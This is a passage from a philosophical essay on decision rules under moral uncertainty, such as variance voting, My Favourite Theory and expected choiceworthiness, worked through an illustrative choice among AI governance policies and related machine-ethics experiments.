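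The other rules give these scores, which are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Rule | Centralize | Distribute | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Max-mean | 0.072 | 0.193 | 0.145 |
| Mean-min | 0.508 | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| Variance | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.215 |

Max-mean gives a different result from the other rules because of how centralizing scores on the extinction view. It is 2.5 points above the mean there, while the worst policy is only 1.5 below, so max-mean shrinks that view's scores more than mean-min does. MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules for this kind of asymmetry. If one view's scores are the negatives of another's, the two views should have equal influence, but max-mean gives more influence to views with a few terrible options, and mean-min to views with a few excellent ones.

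The Borda rule is simpler still. It ignores the distances between options and scores each option by the number ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With the same credences, improving institutions and AI values would win. MacAskill and colleagues use this rule for moral views that only rank the options, but they think it is wrong to discard distances when a view supplies them.

### Why the range rule fails

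The main case against the range rule concerns Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value and 1% in an absolutist view that lying is wrong whatever the consequences. On the utilitarian view, the best possible act is saving ten billion lives, and the worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying.

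Suppose the range rule gives every theory the same best and worst values across all the decisions anyone could face. Lying is then as bad on the absolutist view as creating ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. This happens because the scale given to each theory depends only on its extremes. The absolutist view puts almost every option at one extreme or the other, so the options in an ordinary decision can differ enormously in value, whereas the utilitarian view puts nearly all of them close together in the middle.

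Variance voting gives the absolutist view less weight than the range rule does, because a view that puts its options at two extremes has a large variance for its range. How much this helps Sophie depends on how rare the utilitarian extremes are. Suppose lying would save four people and absolutism forbids half of all options. On the absolutist view, lying is then two standard deviations worse than telling the truth. At 1% credence in absolutism, this outweighs the four lives unless one standard deviation on the utilitarian view is worth less than about 200 lives. The utilitarian extremes are ten billion lives from the middle, so the standard deviation is that small only if they make up less than about 4 in 10¹⁶ of all options. The case is therefore strong evidence against the range rule but weaker evidence for variance voting.

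### Two arguments for variance

Sen and Sepielli thought the choice among these rules was arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord replied with two ways to make "equal say" precise.

The first starts with a view that is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on any choice. The further a view is from indifference, the more influence it has. With four policies, a view's four numbers are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. The extinction view is the point (0, 3, −1, 0). Indifferent views have four equal coordinates, so they form a line. The point on that line nearest the extinction view is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where each coordinate is the extinction view's mean. The distance between the two points is √(0.25 + 6.25 + 2.25 + 0.25) = 3, which is twice the standard deviation. With *n* options, the distance is always √*n* times the standard deviation, so putting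 every view at the same distance from indifference gives them all the same variance.

This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Adding up the differences along each coordinate would instead lead to equalizing the mean absolute deviation from the median option, and taking only the largest difference would lead to the range rule. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure, although it is the only one in this family that treats all directions alike.

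The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. A moral view's voting power is the probability that a tiny increase in credence in it changes the decision, assuming complete uncertainty about how credence is divided among the views. If equal say means equal voting power, the right rule equalizes the average absolute difference in choiceworthiness between pairs of options.

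But a view can treat some decisions as more important than others. A utilitarian would rather decide whether a million people die than whether someone is pricked with a pin. So the paper's measure of voting power combines the chance of changing the decision with how much better the new choice is on the view that gained credence. It measures that improvement in the unit that the normalization rule itself assigns. It proves that variance normalization is the only normalization that equalizes voting power in this sense.

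Variance is the only rule that follows from both arguments, which is the main reason given for preferring it. In the illustrative example, the choice among the better candidate rules does not change which option wins. Centralizing also wins if one equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median (0.507, against 0.267 for improving institutions and AI values) or the average difference between pairs (0.246 against 0.147). The arguments are good reasons to choose variance if one wants equal say, but neither gives a reason to want equal say.

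### Equal say and unequal stakes

Giving each view equal say has a drawback that is easiest to see with only two options. Each view then has just one difference in choiceworthiness, which all of these rules rescale to a standard size. A view on which nearly everything is at stake therefore counts no more than one on which almost nothing is, and the decision becomes a vote weighted by credence. If a government could only approve or reject the illustrative merger, 50% of the credence would favour approval and 50% rejection, and these rules could not break the tie.

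*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht 2023) proposes a rule that gives each view a fixed number of votes to spread over the options. A view with little at stake can divide its votes almost evenly. Leicht's example is a choice between a world of a trillion people with 100 units of wellbeing each and a world of a hundred people with 101 each. Under total utilitarianism, nearly all the votes go to the larger world, while under average utilitarianism they split almost equally, so the total view wins even at fairly low credence.

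The difficulty is that the split depends on where a view's scale starts. In the illustrative example, if extinction is worth 0 and each view has 100 votes, improving institutions and AI values scores 0.96 more than no action, distributing control scores 0.55 more, and centralizing scores 0.70 less. If the worst available policy is worth 0 instead, the rule is identical to mean-min, and centralizing scores highest.

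Leicht regards this freedom as useful because the choice of starting point can reflect a view's stakes. But the three views of AI catastrophe fix only the differences between options, so the decision-maker would have to supply the starting points herself. If she knew how to do that, she would already know a good deal about how the stakes compare. Leicht also concedes that his rule limits the influence of very high stakes, and suggests changing one's credences for such decisions.

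### An option that nobody would choose

The illustrative example can be extended with a fifth policy, a reckless race to build AI. It leads to extinction with probability 15%, survival without control with 10%, ordinary survival in control with 57% and a near-best future with 18%. Compared with no action, it scores 10 points lower on both the extinction and disempowerment views and 2.8 points lower on the potential view. Since it is worse than doing nothing on all three views, one would expect adding it to make no difference.

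With five equally weighted options, however, variance voting favours distributing control, which scores 0.256. Improving institutions and AI values scores 0.224, centralizing −0.177 and the race −1.99. The race is far worse than the other policies on the extinction view, which raises that view's standard deviation from 1.5 to 4.41. Normalization therefore shrinks that view's differences between the other policies to about a third of their former size. The standard deviation on the disempowerment view rises only from 3.19 to 4.83, and on the potential view it falls slightly. In effect, most of the extinction view's influence now goes towards opposing the race, which would not have won anyway.

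This violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing options should not change which ones are best, as long as all the best ones remain. Here distributing control is the best of the five options, but centralizing becomes the best of the remaining four when the race is removed.

MacAskill and colleagues admit the violation and are unsure how serious it is. They consider two reasons for wanting the principle. One is that a person who violates it might accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off, but they cite recent work by Arif Ahmed against this. The other is that in elections, such violations reward voters who misstate their preferences. Moral views are not agents, so they can't vote tactically, but whoever draws up the list of options could still manipulate the result. An official who wants the merger to fail could, without lying, change the recommendation by adding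 an absurd proposal to the briefing paper.

The race matters so much because the narrow version of variance voting uses only the options available to the decision-maker. A broad version would fix the units once, using all the decisions she might face, so adding one policy to a list would hardly change them. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version because it works better with views on which some options are incomparable, and because a person can use it in practice. To use the broad version, she would have to know how centralizing AI development compares with all other possible options, from murder to buying groceries.

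Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reach the opposite conclusion, although two of them also wrote the book. They say that every narrow rule can give circular rankings. In the book's example of a hiring decision, Jason has 30% credence in a view that ranks the applicants A, B, C from best to worst, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. When only two applicants are compared, a narrow rule reduces to a vote weighted by credence, so A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%.

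Their more important reason is that the broad version allows a decision to have higher stakes on one view than on another. They accept that it would be hard to use, but say they are describing the correct choice, not a procedure for finding it. Neither version is satisfactory for decisions about AI. The narrow one can be calculated, but its answer depends on which options are listed. The broad one avoids this problem, but nobody can calculate it.

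### Cloned options

A related problem is that the narrow version's ranking can change when one option is split into several that are almost identical. Suppose the illustrative merger comes in four forms that differ only in which city hosts the headquarters, a detail that would not change anyone's mind about AI policy. If each form counts as a separate option, there are seven options in all, and improving institutions and AI values now comes first with 0.216, ahead of 0.210 for any form of centralizing.

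MacAskill and colleagues solve this with a measure, which assigns each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. Dividing an option also divides its size. If centralizing has a size of one quarter, its four forms have one sixteenth each, and the scores return to their original values. A measure also allows the rule to handle infinitely many options, and many views with no best or worst option, to which the range rule does not apply.

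Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest taking the measure from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the credence she would give to each option before learning anything about the world. They reject using her current credences because each new piece of evidence would then change how the moral views compare. A fundamental prior stays fixed, but people can't easily find out what theirs is, and two people may have different ones.

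The measure does little to solve the problem of the reckless race. Even if the race has a size of only 1% and the other four policies share the rest equally, distributing control still ranks first. Variance squares distances, so a terrible option can change the units even at a very small size. Many conceivable AI policies are terrible and nobody recommends them, so the ranking depends on sizes that are hard to justify to within a percentage point.

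### New evidence about the facts

The calculations above rescale the expected values of policies, which depend on both the probabilities and the values of outcomes. This causes trouble when the probabilities change. Suppose research shows that the illustrative policies affect the risk of extinction only a thousandth as much as the decision-maker thought, and that the rest of the probability belongs to survival without control. Centralizing then has a 4.997% risk of extinction and a 15.003% chance of survival without control, compared with 5.001% and 5.999% for distributing control. The gains on the other two views stay the same because those views value both outcomes at 0.

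The variance-voting scores also stay the same, because the gains on the extinction view and their standard deviation are both a thousandth of their former size. Centralizing still wins with a score of 0.285, although it now lowers the risk of extinction by only 3 in 100,000 and raises the combined risk of extinction and lost control from 15% to 20%.

Sepielli objects that narrow rules can't take high stakes into account. MacAskill and colleagues reply that when two views are incomparable, there is no fact about whether a decision has higher stakes on one than on the other. That reply doesn't work here, because the comparison is within a single view. On the extinction view's own scale, the stakes are a thousandth of what they were before.

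Christian Tarsney found a sharper version of the problem. A person must choose among A, B and C. On her first moral theory, they are worth 20, 10 and 0 in every state of the world. On her second, they are worth 20, 10 and 0 in one state and 0, 10 and 20 in another. She has 4/9 credence in the first theory, 2/9 in the second theory with the first state, and 3/9 in the second theory with the second state. On the second theory, their expected values are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Variance voting scales up these small differences to match the spread of values on the first theory, and C wins because the second theory has 5/9 of her credence.

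She then learns that the first state, in which A was best, doesn't obtain. This raises her credence in the first theory to 4/7 and moves A from worst to best overall.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid the problem in most of their book by assuming that the facts are known, which nobody can assume about AI. They tentatively favour using moral theories to evaluate outcomes and averaging over facts and theories together. If the scale of 0 to 20 applies to outcomes on both of Tarsney's theories, A scores 13.3 against 6.7 for C before the evidence and 11.4 against 8.6 after it, so the reversal disappears. But a moral theory can then no longer have its own attitude to risk. Even if someone has credence in a morality that requires avoiding the worst possible result, the method still averages over the facts when applying that theory.

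In the illustrative example, one can equalize the variance of the four outcomes instead of the four policies. On the extinction view, the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.433. The standard deviation is 0.5 on the disempowerment view and 0.421 on the potential view. These standard deviations are similar enough that a point is worth nearly the same on every view, as in the original calculation. Improving institutions and AI values scores 0.0257, distributing control scores 0.0251, and centralizing scores −0.018, which is below no action.

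MacAskill and colleagues do not propose this exact calculation. They recommend averaging over facts and theories jointly, but they don't say how much weight each outcome should have when calculating the variance. One could weight the outcomes equally, or weight each by its average probability over the four policies. With the probability weights, improving institutions and AI values is further ahead, with 0.028 against 0.025 for distributing control, and centralizing is just above no action at 0.004. But those weights would change whenever the probabilities did, so evidence about AI would again alter how the moral views compare. Equal weights avoid that, but the results then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Splitting ordinary survival into a rich version and a poor one would change the units, just as cloning a policy does.

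Centralizing wins easily when one normalizes over policies but comes last or next to last when one normalizes over outcomes. The decision-maker should therefore not rely on variance voting to justify the merger, especially since the only version that favors it was unaffected by a thousandfold fall in the stakes.

### Why these are not true comparisons

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the rescaled numbers don't show how much is really at stake, because a rule based only on the spread of the numbers gets several cases wrong, some of them already familiar: the two utilitarians who disagree only about animals, the amplified theories, and Beth, who thinks that pleasure and accomplishment are incomparable.

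Their most vivid case is Meursault, who starts with common-sense morality and gradually becomes a nihilist. He decides first that art has no value, then that other people give him no reasons to act, and finally that even his own happiness is worthless. It seems natural to say that he sees less and less at stake as he goes along. If statistical rules gave the true comparison, the stakes would stay constant until the last step, because the remaining values would grow to compensate each time he gave one up. At the last step, the stakes would drop to zero.

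Something similar could happen to a person who moves from the potential view to the extinction view because she stops caring about everything except survival. She should now think that less depends on AI policy than she did before. Variance voting treats the two views as if the same amount depended on AI policy under each. This is an acceptable way to decide when the two views can't be compared, but it gives her no reason to believe that the stakes are equal.

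One should therefore use a true comparison wherever there is one. MacAskill and colleagues advise people to keep comparable views on their common scale and normalize them as a group. In the illustrative example, a point may well be worth the same on the extinction and disempowerment views, since a person can move from one to the other by changing her mind about a single outcome. Suppose only the potential view can't be compared with the others. Averaging the variances of the extinction and disempowerment views gives them a shared standard deviation of 2.49. Distributing control then scores 0.46, improving institutions and AI values scores 0.21, and centralizing scores −0.28. So even the narrow version, applied to the original four policies, favours centralizing only if someone with some credence in both the extinction and disempowerment views can't compare them either.

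### Tests with artificial agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tests variance voting on software agents that learn by trial and error. The agents moved around a small grid based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless someone diverts it towards a bystander. A utilitarian score counted everyone harmed, while a deontological score, based on duties, counted only harm that the agent caused. The paper varies the number of people on the track from 1 to 10 and the credence in each theory, and maps the resulting choices.

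Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with their own method, Nash voting, which gives each theory a budget of votes and has a separate learning program spend it to get the best result for that theory. In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting followed whichever theory had more credence, no matter how many people were on the track. Variance voting diverted the trolley more readily as the number grew. A purely narrow rule could not have done this with two options. It was possible here because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations an agent met, which is closer to the broad version.

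In a second problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. The utilitarian theory favoured pushing and the deontological theory favoured doing nothing, while diverting was a tolerable compromise under both. Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences in the two theories were similar, but Nash voting almost never did, because each program used its votes tactically to support its top-ranked option.

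The third problem resembles the reckless race. The researchers gave the agent a "doomsday" button worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Under variance voting, the agent never chose the button, but in many situations the button's presence changed its choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. For a single decision with five people on the track, the button raises the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley from 50% to an estimated 89%. Nash voting was unaffected. The researchers could have removed the button because it was worst on both theories, but they saw no obvious way to extend this remedy to more complicated cases.

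These experiments were small even for 2021. The researchers chose the moral scores by hand, trained each variant once and needed less than a day on a single processor. The experiments show that the dependence on irrelevant options occurs in a learning system as well as in contrived tables, but they can't show which rule is morally right.

Some later work on machine ethics avoids normalization. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), Szabo, Such and colleagues argue against simply normalizing away large differences in stakes, because the size of a score expresses how strong an obligation is. They assume that the theories already share a scale, and they combine the scores using a median, or a mean that leaves out extremes, instead of the ordinary average. MacAskill and colleagues designed variance voting for theories that don't share a scale, so the two proposals address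 different problems. Before using either, a designer has to decide whether scores from different moral theories can be meaningfully compared.

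## Acting on the most probable definition

The simplest way to handle moral doubt is to act on the view one finds most likely and ignore the rest. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. The decision-maker in the illustrative example has 50% credence in the extinction view, more than in either of the others, so under this rule she should centralize AI development.

Edward Gracely proposed the rule in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) observes that many people already behave this way. They identify as Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires. Someone does the same if they judge every AI policy by its effect on the risk of extinction while admitting that other things might matter too.

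Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule at length in a 2014 paper. Its great attraction is that it doesn't require comparing stakes across views, which they think would be arbitrary. The decision-maker only has to know which view she finds most credible and which option is best on it, not whether a point on the potential view is worth 1 or 10 points on the others. Adding the reckless race to the list of policies doesn't change her choice either, because centralizing is still the best option on the extinction view. And as long as she finds the same view most credible, and that view ranks options consistently, no series of trades can lead her in a circle and leave her worse off by its standards.

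The simple version of the rule needs repair when two views are tied for most probable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either view each time he acts, the rule permits him to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore forbid him to follow the tied view he violated most recently. Sabotaging the clinic violates the pro-choice view, so he must then keep following the pro-life one. This makes him consistent, but it lets an arbitrary first choice settle all the later ones.

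Options can also tie on the favourite view. If the decision-maker could choose only between doing nothing and improving institutions and AI values, the two would be equally good on the extinction view. The simple rule would then allow her to do nothing, although the policy is 9 points better on the potential view and no worse on any other. Gustafsson and Torpman's version breaks the tie using the next most credible view. The options also tie on the disempowerment view, so she follows the potential view and improves institutions and AI values.

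### How many views are there?

Which view is most probable depends on what counts as a single view. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. My Favourite Theory requires her to kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. My Favourite Theory now forbids the killing, although both versions of utilitarianism still favour it.

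The extinction view can divide in the same way. As Greaves's definitions show, a person who wants to prevent extinction may care about the human species or about Earth-originating intelligent life of any kind. Suppose the decision-maker notices this difference and splits her 50% credence in the extinction view between the two.

| View | Credence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction view, the human species | 26% | Centralize AI development |
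| Extinction view, Earth-originating intelligent life | 24% | Centralize AI development |
| Disempowerment view | 38% | Distribute control |
| Potential view | 12% | Improve institutions and AI values |

In the illustrative example, extinction leaves no worthy successors, so both versions of the extinction view agree on the value of every outcome. But the disempowerment view is now the one she considers most probable, so the rule requires her to distribute control, even though she has not changed her opinion of any policy. Under expected choiceworthiness, splitting the extinction view would make no difference, because 0.26 × 3 + 0.24 × 3 = 0.50 × 3.

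Gustafsson and Torpman answer with a criterion for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This removes the arbitrariness, but it has strange results. If she might someday have to decide whether machines may replace humanity, the two versions of the extinction view are separate theories, and she should distribute control today. If she is certain that she will never face that choice, they are one theory, and she should centralize. It is hard to see why the possibility of facing a choice about successors should determine what she does about a merger that doesn't involve successors.

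MacAskill and colleagues make the more serious objection that the criterion divides most people's beliefs so finely that their favourite theory has hardly any credence. In their example, Tracy can provide either a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, or a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure exactly how much extra weight the badly off should get. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of it, which disagree only in rare cases, and 2% in utilitarianism. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution, but the rule requires her to choose the unequal one because utilitarianism is the single theory she finds most likely.

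Views about losing control can be divided just as finely. Suppose someone has 2% credence in the extinction view and 98% in the view that survival without control is much worse than survival with it, but can't say how much worse. She spreads the 98% evenly over 98 values for survival without control, from 0 to 0.6 on a scale where survival with control is 1. With the probabilities of the illustrative example, distributing control is best on all 98 views. But any two of them differ on some possible gamble, so each may count as a separate theory with 1% credence. My Favourite Theory then follows the extinction view and favours centralizing. The rule thus gives an advantage to views simple enough to have only one version.

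Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that one should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a different rule with its own problems. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, but then there is a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that a theory containing an arbitrary number may deserve to lose out, since arbitrariness is a defect.

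The point about grouping has some merit, but a person can see that 98 nearly identical views belong together without a principle that sorts every case. The point about arbitrariness seems to involve double counting, because Tracy presumably already took arbitrariness into account when deciding how credible each version is.

### My Favourite Option

If the trouble comes from counting theories, one can instead add up the credence in the theories that favour each option. My Favourite Option does this and chooses the option most likely to be right. Under this rule, Tracy should choose the equal distribution, which has a 98% probability of being right. The decision-maker should centralize whether or not she divides the extinction view, because both versions of that view rank centralizing first and their credences add up to 50%.

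This rule is still sensitive to small differences between views. Suppose the merger could come with or without a modest fund to preserve human knowledge for machine successors. The merger is very slightly better without the fund on the species version of the extinction view, and very slightly better with it on the intelligent-life version. These two versions agree about nearly everything, but they now split the support for the merger, as two similar candidates split a vote. Neither form of the merger is more than 26% likely to be the best option, so distributing control wins with 38%.

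My Favourite Option can also recommend a different option when others are removed. With credences of 49%, 39% and 12% in the three views, centralizing control is the most likely of the original four options to be best. But if the only options are centralizing and distributing control, distributing is better on both the disempowerment and potential views, so it has a 51% probability of being the better option. Choices between pairs can even form a cycle, as they did with Jason's three job applicants. My Favourite Theory avoids both problems because it follows only one view.

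### Options that no view ranks first

Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that someone has 51% credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it and 49% credence that it is far worse. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Refusing would be a minor wrong if the difference between doing and allowing harm is irrelevant, but going ahead would be a grave wrong if the difference matters. Both rules require her to go ahead, which seems reckless.

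A sceptic can reply that the words "minor" and "grave" depend on a common scale, but the same insensitivity appears within a single view. If research showed, as in the earlier objection to variance voting, that centralizing hardly reduces the risk of extinction, both rules would still select it.

People don't usually handle uncertainty about facts by considering only the most likely possibility. In the example, the most likely outcome under every policy is that humanity survives and stays in control. A planner who considered only that outcome would see no difference between the policies and would never consider extinction.

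The neglect of stakes is easiest to see when the best compromise is not the top choice on any view. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with 50 units of welfare and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets the whole vial, she survives with 100 units and Anne dies. If Susan divides it, each survives with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

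| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare has full value (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Divide the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan should surely divide the drug. Yet she is certain that this is not the best option, since on each view another option is slightly better. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option therefore both rule it out and allow her to give all of the drug to either patient. The case is also a reason not to describe moral uncertainty as a question of which theory to accept, as Jacob Ross has done, because Susan should not act as if either theory were true.

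Suppose she could also pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought about animals for many years. It seems obvious that she should buy it. But if she currently favours the view that only humans count, the letter is a waste by that standard, because it costs money and can only lead her to give Anne less of the drug. Someone who strictly follows My Favourite Theory would have no reason to investigate whether her favourite is correct, unless moral knowledge has value under that theory. In AI policy, this would mean that an organisation devoted to preventing extinction should spend nothing on investigating whether extinction is the right thing to worry about.

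The illustrative example can include a compromise like Susan's. Let a fifth policy, a shared merger, combine the AGI projects but divide authority over them among several governments and courts. It leads to extinction with probability 2.5%, survival without control with 9%, ordinary survival in control with 65.5% and a near-best future with 23%. The gains over no action, with a point worth the same on every view, are:

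| Policy | Extinction view (0.50) | Disempowerment view (0.38) | Potential view (0.12) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralize AI development | +3 | −5 | −5 | −1.0 |
| Distribute control | −1 | +4 | +2.2 | +1.28 |
| Improve institutions and AI values | 0 | 0 | +9 | +1.08 |
| Shared merger | +2.5 | +3.5 | +3.05 | +2.95 |

The shared merger ranks second on all three views but has the highest expected choiceworthiness by a wide margin. My Favourite Theory still selects plain centralizing, which scores half a point higher than the merger on the extinction view and more than eight points lower on each of the others. Under My Favourite Option, the merger has no chance of being right because no view ranks it first.

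This result hardly depends on the assumption of equal units. The shared merger has the highest expected choiceworthiness until a point on the potential view is worth about 3.6 points on the other two. It also wins under variance voting, with 1.29 against 0.24 for the runner-up, and under the Borda rule. So a person who doubts that anyone can compare stakes across views can still prefer a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point with the example of Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realization. The philosopher James Hudson named these two as values that nobody could compare. But Rebecca doesn't need an exact rate of exchange to see that she should give up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation if that lets her have almost all of both.

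### A plan that every theory ranks lower

Gustafsson has since argued against the rule he once defended, because of a problem that arises when credences change. His argument doesn't involve any comparison across theories.

A person has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper makes a compelling argument for one of them, and thinks it equally likely to be either. Reading the paper will raise her credence in the theory it supports to, say, 60%. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other.

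My Favourite Theory requires the risky option whichever theory the paper supports. Suppose T1 is true. By her own credences, there is then a 60% chance that the paper supports T1, in which case the risky option is worth 5, and a 40% chance that it supports T2, in which case the risky option is worth 1. Always taking the risk is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1, while always playing safe is worth 4. The two theories are symmetrical, so the figures are the same if T2 is true. Before she reads the paper, she can therefore be certain that her plan has a lower expected value than always playing safe, whichever theory is true. The same holds whenever the paper would raise her credence in the theory it supports to more than 50% but less than 75%.

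Oddly, the options in this case depend on what the paper argues. Gustafsson removes this dependence in a longer version, where a separate random event determines which choice she faces. With the same credences, My Favourite Theory then leads to a plan worth 5.3 on each theory, although a plan worth 6 is available.

Most other methods that avoid comparing stakes fail in the same way. When she finally chooses, she has only two options, so variance voting and the range rule side with the theory that has 60% credence. The Borda rule scores the risky option at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the safe one at −0.2. My Favourite Option selects the risky option because it is 60% likely to be right. Gustafsson thinks the difficulty is general. If one can't say anything about the stakes, siding with the more credible theory seems to be the only way to choose between two options, and doing so each time produces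 the inferior plan.

MacAskill and colleagues had replied to an earlier argument by Gustafsson about inferior sequences of choices. They say that whether their account leads to such sequences depends on whether a person should foresee her future choices and pick the best sequence. In the new paper's case, planning helps at first. If she applies the Borda rule or the range rule to complete plans before reading, always playing safe ranks best.

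Gustafsson objects that she must then stick to the plan after reading the paper, when her method favours the risky option of the two she still has. To choose the safe one, she has to ignore what she has just learned about morality or let her choice depend on options she can no longer reach. He sees no reason why she should defer to the plan she made before reading the paper. This objection is strong for a person deciding alone but weaker for a government, which often has good reasons to bind itself in advance and can do so by law. However, a law that fixes AI policy regardless of later moral argument has an obvious drawback.

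Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem without any such commitment, provided that the rate of exchange between the theories stays the same throughout. If a point is worth the same on both, the risky option scores 3.4 and the safe one 4, whatever the paper says. Even a lopsided rate works. If a point on T2 is always worth a tenth of a point on T1, she takes the risk when the paper supports T1 and plays safe when it supports T2. That plan is worth 4.6 on T1 and 2.8 on T2, so it is better than always playing safe on one theory and worse on the other. (The credences must also be the same for every option within a decision, or the trouble of Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot returns.)

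Gustafsson still regards every rate of exchange as arbitrary, but he concludes that maximizing expected value might be the best approach anyway, unless rationality forbids moral uncertainty altogether. His argument gives the decision-maker in the illustrative example a reason to fix how much a point on each view is worth and keep to it, even if she picked the number without much confidence. Recalculating the units for every new list of policies, as narrow variance voting does, could lead her to choose plans that are worse on all her views.

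### Following the most probable group of views

Christian Tarsney suggested a coarser version of My Favourite Theory that groups views that can be compared. One picks the group with the most credence and maximizes expected choiceworthiness within it. This is a natural answer to the counting problem. The two versions of the extinction view agree about so much that they are easy to compare, so they form a group with 50% credence and the split no longer matters.

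The winning policy then depends on which views are comparable. The table uses the original four policies and assumes that a point is worth the same on any two comparable views.

| Comparable views | Most probable group | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Extinction view, 50% | Centralize AI development |
| Extinction and disempowerment | Both together, 88% | Distribute control |
| Extinction and potential | Both together, 62% | Improve institutions and AI values |
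| Disempowerment and potential | Tied with the extinction view, 50% each | Distribute control or centralize |
| All three | All three, 100% | Distribute control |

If all three definitions are comparable, the rule is the same as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The extinction and disempowerment views are probably the easiest pair to compare, and if they are grouped together, the rule favours distributing control whether or not the potential view is added on equal units. Someone who accepts that these two views are comparable therefore has no reason to centralize control merely because the extinction view is the most probable of the three.

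The coarse version keeps some of the old faults when theories can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if Tracy can't compare any of her 98 versions of prioritarianism with one another, each forms its own group, and she must still follow the theory in which she has 2% credence. A group with 49% credence has no influence against one with 51%, even if the larger group's preference is slight. Gustafsson's case of the new paper also counts against this version if T1 and T2 belong to different groups.

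## When one view dominates the sum

Under the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, a view's influence depends on its stakes as well as the decision-maker's credence in it. A view with large stakes can therefore settle a decision even if the decision-maker thinks it is unlikely to be true, which is called swamping. Because the stakes are finite, a low enough credence would end the swamping.

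Fanaticism is a property of decision rules and involves stakes with no upper limit. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) calls a decision theory fanatical if it prefers even the tiniest chance of a large enough finite gain to a sure gain. When such a rule is applied to moral views, a view with any credence above zero determines the choice if its stakes are high enough, and infinite stakes are the extreme case.

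Swamping is sometimes reasonable. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that people lock their bicycles even when the chance of theft on a given day is below 5%, because turning a key is so much less trouble than losing the bicycle.

### How little credence is enough

In the illustrative example, let *c* be the credence in the potential view, and divide the rest between the other two views in their usual proportion of 50 to 38. On those two views together, distributing control gains an average of (50 × (−1) + 38 × 4) / 88 = 1.159 points, while improving institutions and AI values gains nothing. If a point on the potential view is worth *k* points on the others, the scores are

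- distribute control: 1.159(1 − *c*) + 2.2*kc*
- improve institutions and AI values: 9*kc*

Improving has the higher expected choiceworthiness when 6.8*kc* > 1.159(1 − *c*), or equivalently *c* / (1 − *c*) > 0.1705 / *k*.

| Value of *k* | Credence in the potential view above which improving beats distributing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.17% |

At these credences, the potential view only shifts effort from one useful policy to another, but it could also lead to serious harm. Suppose improving institutions and AI values also raised the risk of extinction from 5% to 10% and lowered the chance of ordinary survival by the same 5 points. That policy would then be 5 points worse than doing nothing on both the extinction and disempowerment views. With *k* at 100 and only 1% credence in the potential view, it would still rank first, with 3.55 points against 3.35 for distributing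 control.

Brian Hedden gives an extreme example, a policy that quadruples the world's population while halving average happiness. If each of the original six billion people has one unit of happiness, total happiness rises from 6 billion units to 12 billion, while the average falls by half a unit. The gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view, so one chance in 12 billion that the total view is right is enough for the policy to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Hedden's figure of 99.9999999916% is the corresponding credence in the average view.

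### Views that count a vast future

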